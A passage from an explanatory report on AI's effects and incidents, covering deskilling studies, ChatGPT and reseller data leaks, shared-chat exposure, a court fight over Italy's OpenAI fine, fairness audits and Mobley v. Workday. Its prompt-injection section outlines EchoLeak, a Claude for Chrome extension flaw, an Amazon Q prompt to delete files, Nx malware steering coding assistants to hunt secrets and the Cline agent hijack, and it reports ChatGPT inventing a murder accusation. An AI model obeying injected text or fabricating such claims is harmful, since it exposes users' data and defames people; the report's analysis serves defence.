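The inexperienced doctors did their final set of examinations about two years after their first, on average. Most people improve over two years of practice, and this improvement could hide some harm from AI. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final period, too few for a reliable rate.

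According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues studied a detection tool over a longer continuous period, three years, and found that doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, but practice could again explain this. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

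### Is there evidence of long-term decline?

Unlike most of the experiments on learning, the colonoscopy studies measure an established skill in people who use it at work. The Polish result is a reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it covers only a few months, and the longer studies did not find a lasting loss. Spotting a growth on a screen is very different from judging an argument or planning an essay, so the loss in Poland and the stable results elsewhere may not apply to chatbots.

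Gerlich, Lee and colleagues, and Farhat studied broader kinds of thinking, and the last two looked at people who use chatbots. But each study assessed participants at only one point in time. If heavy users score lower than light users, we can't tell whether their thinking declined, because nobody knows how the same people would have scored before they began to use AI.

*Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a theoretical review suggesting that relying on AI can erode specific learned skills, while basic mental abilities are probably more resilient. A programmer might forget how to write a certain kind of code without becoming worse at reasoning in general. Testing this would require repeatedly measuring people's specific skills and general reasoning while they work without AI. For colonoscopy, Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials,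 in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and another without it, in random order.

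## Incidents and measurements from systems in use

Company notices, court files and news reports record what has gone wrong with language models in everyday use. Most concern leaked data. It is hard to learn much from a leak without knowing whether the data came from the model's memory, from the service that runs the model, or through an agent working for the user.

### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

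On 20 March 2023 some ChatGPT users found the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and traced the fault to redis-py, a free software library its servers used to fetch stored user information.

The library kept a pool of connections and reused them. Each connection returned replies in the order it received the requests. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed on the connection and went to the next person's request. Most of these mix-ups caused an error message, but if the leftover data had the expected format, the website displayed it as the second person's own. A change that OpenAI made to its servers at 1 a.m. that day caused many more cancellations, and so more mix-ups.

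The bug may also have revealed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached a stranger, because someone had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page at the right time.

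The language model played no part in the incident. An online shop that used the same library in the same way could also have mixed up its customers.

### What people pasted in and shared

Samsung employees disclosed company data by entering it into ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) reported that one employee uploaded confidential source code and asked for help fixing a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to have minutes written. Samsung then temporarily banned such tools. According to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times (2023), Samsung expressed concern in a memo that the data was now on outside servers, where it would be hard to retrieve or delete, and might be disclosed to other users.

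There is no public evidence that another user received the code. The "leak" was the upload itself. The code could have reached a stranger through the model only if OpenAI had trained on it, the model had memorised it, and someone had prompted for it.

Sharing features have exposed far more conversations. When a user presses "share", the chatbot's website puts a copy of the conversation at a separate web address, and anyone with the address can open it. Search engines can also list the page if they find the address and the site does not block listing.

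| Service | Chats that turned up in search engines | How they became public |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, summer 2025 | Nearly 4,500 in one search; almost 100,000 by a later count | Users chose an option that made a shared chat discoverable |
| Grok, August 2025 | More than 370,000 | Users pressed "share", often without knowing that search engines could find the page |
| Claude, July 2026 | A long list, with no published total | Users shared a link; Anthropic says it gives search engines no list of such links |

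The two ChatGPT figures differ greatly depending on who did the counting. Fast Company found the smaller number in a search before OpenAI removed the option, according to The Washington Times (2025). The larger number comes from Forbes, as cited in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026). *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) gives the figure for Grok and mentions hundreds of sensitive prompts, including medical and psychological questions. Hundreds out of 370,000 would be roughly one in 1,000, but that is a minimum, since probably nobody has read them all.

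At the end of July 2025, OpenAI withdrew the option to make ChatGPT conversations discoverable on Google (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the feature gave people too many chances to "accidentally share things they didn't intend to". *The ChatGPT sharing dialog* (Willison, 2025) treats the episode as proof that privacy settings are hard to design. Users had actively chosen to make their chats discoverable, but many misunderstood what they had agreed to.

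Some of the Claude conversations reportedly contained names, addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys. Anthropic replied that people who share a conversation make it publicly accessible, and that nobody can guess the links. That is accurate, but someone who sends a link to one colleague probably doesn't think of it as publishing. When Nolan wrote about the case, the search that had revealed the chats no longer worked, but many of the links still opened for anyone who had them.

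### Storage, trackers and resellers

Many people reach a language model through a smaller company that resells access to it, so the safety of their prompts depends on how well that company protects its storage. One such reseller, 302.ai, left a storage area open to the internet. The news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files there, including more than 144,000 chat logs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Fadilpašić's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (2026) gives a slightly higher total. By either count, chat logs made up less than 1% of the files, so the total is a poor guide to how many conversations were at risk. Nobody has confirmed that a criminal found the files before Cybernews did.

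Agents can also disclose data through screenshots. In *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* (September 2026), Fadilpašić described agents that had left screenshots containing companies' sensitive data publicly accessible. An agent that takes a screenshot to check its work can capture whatever else is on the screen and put the image somewhere its user never looks.

Chatbot websites also disclose some data by design. For *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) visited 42 of these sites with a browser modified to record what data it sent and which user action triggered it. Twenty-one of the sites passed conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and nine passed on users' prompts word for word. Many also sent the user's email address, which allows a tracker to connect a conversation with a person. Even a title alone, such as "Custody after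 divorce", can reveal private information.

The sites' owners had installed the trackers themselves, as owners of online shops and newspapers do, but people tell a chatbot far more than they reveal by browsing those sites. Bekos and colleagues counted sites rather than users. Their figure of 21% (nine of 42) gives a small legal-advice bot the same weight as a service with a hundred million users, so it does not mean that trackers receive 21% of all prompts.

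Attackers can also steal the data that tracking companies collect. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen the names and email addresses of some of its developer customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. OpenAI said the theft did not include any chats.

In a 2026 measurement, the security researcher HD Moore and his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each prompt went to one provider and contained a different fake secret, such as a password or the key to an empty cloud account. If anyone later tried to use a secret, the researchers would know which service had leaked it.

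Strangers used some of the fake secrets that had been planted in AI prompts. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, reported that attackers had broken into three providers without the providers noticing, that resellers had logged prompts, and that services had ignored privacy settings. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, gave a similar summary. Dragos, which published the study, sells security, so it gains from bad news. But the design is hard to fault, because an outsider is very unlikely to type a random key by accident. The study probably missed some leaks, since a thief who reads a prompt and does nothing with it leaves no trace. The count of three breached providers also doesn't measure how likely any one prompt is to leak.

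A court can order a company to disclose users' chats. In May 2025, in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to keep chats that it would normally have deleted at users' request. Its duty to keep new chats ended that September. The court later required OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

### Has memorisation leaked less?

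In all these cases the data came from databases, web pages, screenshots or network traffic. No one has shown that any of it came from a model's weights. Other records include leaks from a model's memory, but the known cases are few and mostly of a different kind.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which represents German songwriters, after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics. The case involved no private information about anyone, and the web holds many copies of song lyrics, as it does of the novels that researchers have extracted from commercial systems.

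In March 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had told a man who asked about himself that he had murdered two of his sons. The crime was invented, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The model may have memorised these details or partly guessed them, but either way the false accusation did more harm than the true facts.

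The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, sometimes cited as an early example, also leaked data from storage. In 2021 its users noticed that it was producing real names and addresses from other people's private messages. It picked its replies from a database of those messages.

The pattern may be misleading because some leaks are easier to notice than others. A user who sees a stranger's chat titles knows at once that something is wrong, but a user who reads an unfamiliar phone number in a chatbot's answer can't tell whether it is real, and its owner never hears of it. If storage leaks and leaks from memory were equally common, but people noticed half of the storage leaks and only one in 1,000 of the leaks from memory, the records would show 500 storage leaks for every leak from memory.

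Laboratory tests, which don't depend on anyone noticing a leak, also suggest that a chatbot rarely produces a private person's details from memory in ordinary use. One database fault can expose thousands of complete conversations along with the account holders' names, whereas a model outputs memorised text one passage at a time. There is good evidence that software faults, sharing features and people's own uploads have leaked more of what users tell chatbots than memorisation has. The evidence is weaker for people whose details were only in the training data, because hardly anyone is in a position to notice when those details leak.

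### The Italian case

Italy's data protection authority opened an inquiry after reading about the March 2023 fault in the press, and on 30 March it provisionally barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT there. On 11 April the authority agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI met nine demands.

Most of the demands concerned people's rights over the data that OpenAI trains on, rather than software bugs. OpenAI added a form for objecting to this use, a way for users to keep their chats out of training, a link to its privacy policy where people sign up, and a question about users' age. These changes stayed in place after the ban ended and are arguably the most useful result of the case.

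Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* quoted the authority's view that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis". The authority also objected that OpenAI had not reported the fault to it, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not run the information campaign that Italy had demanded.

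OpenAI replied that it had contacted everyone who might have been affected by the fault, including 440 people in Italy, and had told the Irish regulator on 23 March 2023, assuming that Ireland would inform the other regulators. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali answered that OpenAI had no European base on that date, so Italy was entitled to its own notice. For training, OpenAI relied on its "legitimate interest", a ground that European law allows if a company has weighed its own interests against people's rights. OpenAI's first draft of that assessment dated from February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's release and even longer after the training.

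The authority also found that OpenAI's privacy policy of March 2023, available only in English, covered ChatGPT users but not people whose data OpenAI had collected from the web. OpenAI told the authority that more than 99% of its pretraining data came from public sources, and that it could not exclude all personal information because models need such information to learn how language works. When OpenAI could not correct a false statement about someone, it blocked the model from giving information about that person.

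No court has decided who was right. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because Italy no longer had the power to make it. Under European rules, a company with a base in the European Union answers mainly to the regulator of the country where that base is. Ireland had formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after Italy brought its charges and nearly nine months before Italy imposed the fine.

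Italy's data protection authority argued that the change of lead regulator did not matter for violations that were already over. The judge disagreed, and held that a case must move to the new lead regulator if the change happens before a final decision. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), other European regulators with open cases against OpenAI had passed their files to the Irish regulator, and only the Italian authority had continued with its own.

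The allegations therefore remain open. ADVANT Nctm, a law firm, presumes that the Irish regulator will take them up, but PPC Land notes that the judgment did not address whether or when it would. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali describes its decision as "temporarily removed" from its website. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up the enforcement record as one fine and "zero survivors", which leaves out the €5 million that Italy fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika in 2025. In May 2026, Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start, PPC Land reported.

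### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

Most well-known cases of prompt injection are demonstrations in which researchers attack a real product, tell its maker, and publish after the maker has had a chance to fix it. They prove that an attack was possible, but not that any criminal used it.

The security company Aim Security disclosed the most important of these, EchoLeak, in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. A single email from a stranger could make Copilot pass on confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. Copilot had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that it had affected no customers. Microsoft is in the best position to know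 because it holds the logs, but it also has an interest in reporting that no customers were affected.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams compromised AI agents in different ways within about ten days in July 2026. One attack planted false material in an agent's memory. In another, Manifold Security showed that any other extension in the same browser could start certain built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and so make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold considered the flaw most serious for people who had allowed Claude to act without asking.

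In the Claude for Chrome case, the assistant failed to check whether a command really came from the user, whereas in EchoLeak it mistook a stranger's text for an instruction. The Claude for Chrome failure was an ordinary programming fault. A check in the surrounding software would have helped, but a better-trained model would not have.

In July 2025 an attacker inserted a prompt into Amazon's Q coding assistant instructing it to delete users' files and cloud data. Amazon released the altered version before anyone noticed, but said no customer had lost anything.

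The following month, criminals added malicious code to several versions of Nx, a tool that programmers use to build software. On victims' computers, the code looked for AI coding assistants and prompted them to search for passwords and other secrets. Researchers later found more than 1,000 working access keys among the stolen data. The criminals got into the computers through Nx and used the assistants only to search them.

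The clearest case of harm through prompt injection involves Cline, another coding assistant. In February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan explained how a stranger could hijack the AI agent that sorted the project's bug reports and use it to reach the project's publishing credentials. Days later someone, apparently using this weakness, published an unauthorised version of Cline that installed a second AI agent on users' computers without asking. This version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times. Some of those downloads were by automated systems, so fewer people were probably affected. The second agent was not itself malicious, but a more hostile attacker could have installed something worse in the same way.

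*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents. This shows interest and gives reason to expect more attacks, but it isn't evidence that anyone has been harmed. Security companies also publish large counts of attempted injections. These counts usually cover suspicious text that a filter caught, which may include harmless pranks and researchers' own tests, and they seldom include whether an agent obeyed the injected instructions. A developer's statement about one incident, with the number of downloads or stolen keys, is firmer evidence than a large count of blocked attempts.

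Few victims of prompt injection appear in public records, given how often the attacks succeed in laboratory tests. Attackers may still find ordinary fraud easier, and many agents have only recently gained access to anything worth stealing. Some victims may also not know they were attacked. If one line in an email made an assistant forward a file, the user would see only a normal summary of the email.

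### Users' names and real ChatGPT answers

Bias is harder to spot in a single conversation than a leak, so evidence from real use has to come from someone who can compare many conversations. OpenAI did this in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) to find out whether a user's name changed ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT often has access to the name because the user has mentioned it and the service has saved it.

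Researchers took real user requests and had the model answer each one more than once, changing only the user's name. GPT-4o then compared the answers and judged whether any difference reflected a harmful stereotype, so employees did not have to read private chats. To check GPT-4o's judgments, the researchers gave human raters some public prompts. GPT-4o agreed with the raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race.

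In one example, when asked for five simple projects for "ECE", the older GPT-3.5 suggested early childhood education projects to Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to William. On average, the answers were equally good whatever the user's name. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for some kinds of task in older models. Requests to write a story produced the most stereotypes, probably because the model has to invent the characters.

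The low rate of one in 1,000 is an average over everything people ask for, including recipes and spreadsheet formulas, where a stereotype would hardly fit. The study covered only one cue and did not test facts that users mention about themselves or dialect, which had revealed strong hidden associations in audits. OpenAI chose the method, supplied the data and used its own model to judge its product. Outsiders can't repeat the study because they don't have the conversations.

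OpenAI published a similar estimate for politics in October 2025. It applied its test of political slant to a sample of real conversations and found signs of bias in fewer than 0.01% of answers. This average is even less informative than the earlier one because it includes answers that have nothing to do with politics. If one conversation in 100 is about politics, 0.01% of all answers could be up to 1% of the political ones.

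### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's software and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday in California for discrimination based on race, age and disability. He and four others claim that Workday's tools were trained on biased data or repeat and worsen employers' past discrimination (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

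Workday only supplies software to the employers who do the hiring. The court rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency. But it accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers, since they had plausibly handed over to it their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). If that view prevails, a company that sells a biased tool can be liable for the tool's effects on applicants.

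On 16 May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, Fisher Phillips reported. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. This figure counts applications rather than people, and nobody has shown how many of the rejections an algorithm decided.

The next orders attracted more attention than they deserved, because they did not decide whether the software discriminates. On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides only whether the plaintiffs would have a case if everything they say were true. Heather Bussing, a lawyer, read the order of 6 March 2026 after seeing confusing reports about it, and concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that, in effect, little had changed. In June the judge, Rita Lin, again let most of the claims go ahead, as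 GPA reported in *Judge denies Workday's application to dismiss hiring bias allegations* (2026). The law firm Duane Morris stressed that this was not a final ruling either. Workday denies the claims and says that its tools do not make hiring decisions.

The plaintiffs will not necessarily have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. They can try to show that the software rejects one group much more often than another without good reason. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat it as a warning sign if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of another's. If 20% of Black applicants and 30% of White applicants get through, the ratio is 67%. Workday has tested its software for bias, but in 2026 a judge ruled that it need not hand over the data because lawyer-client privilege covers them, according to Law360. The evidence most useful to the public may therefore stay secret.

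The Workday case is weak evidence about language models, however it ends. The complaint is about screening software in general, and the age claim covers applications from September 2020 onwards, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Audits have found that recent language models often favour Black and female applicants over otherwise identical ones, so a verdict on Workday's older tools could not be applied to these models.

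### What the records leave out

Entries in databases of AI incidents need checking before they are used to count harm. *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is dated June 2026, although its AI-written summary correctly places the events in 2023. A count of entries by year would therefore put the leak in the wrong year. News databases also tend to follow media attention, so entries can increase because more journalists are covering AI.

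Fines are no better as a measure, because only 1.3% of cases under European data protection law ended in one between 2018 and 2023, according to official figures cited by PPC Land. The Italian fine against OpenAI no longer stands, for a reason unrelated to the company's conduct.

Hardly any of these records include the number of uses, which is needed to calculate a rate. The 370,000 Grok chats might be most of the conversations that users had shared or a small fraction of them. A leak that affects 1,000 people affects 10% of users if the service has 10,000 users, but only one in a million if it has a billion.

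Rare faults in very large services are also the most likely to go unrecorded. Suppose a fault affects one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or 1,200 people every week. If one in 10,000 of them recognises the problem and reports it publicly, a report will appear about once every eight weeks, and each will look like an isolated complaint. Only the company could see that the complaints are related, and it would have to look for the connection.

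There are no incident records for effects on human thinking. A person whose skills fade over several years can't report a date when it happened and has no company to complain to.
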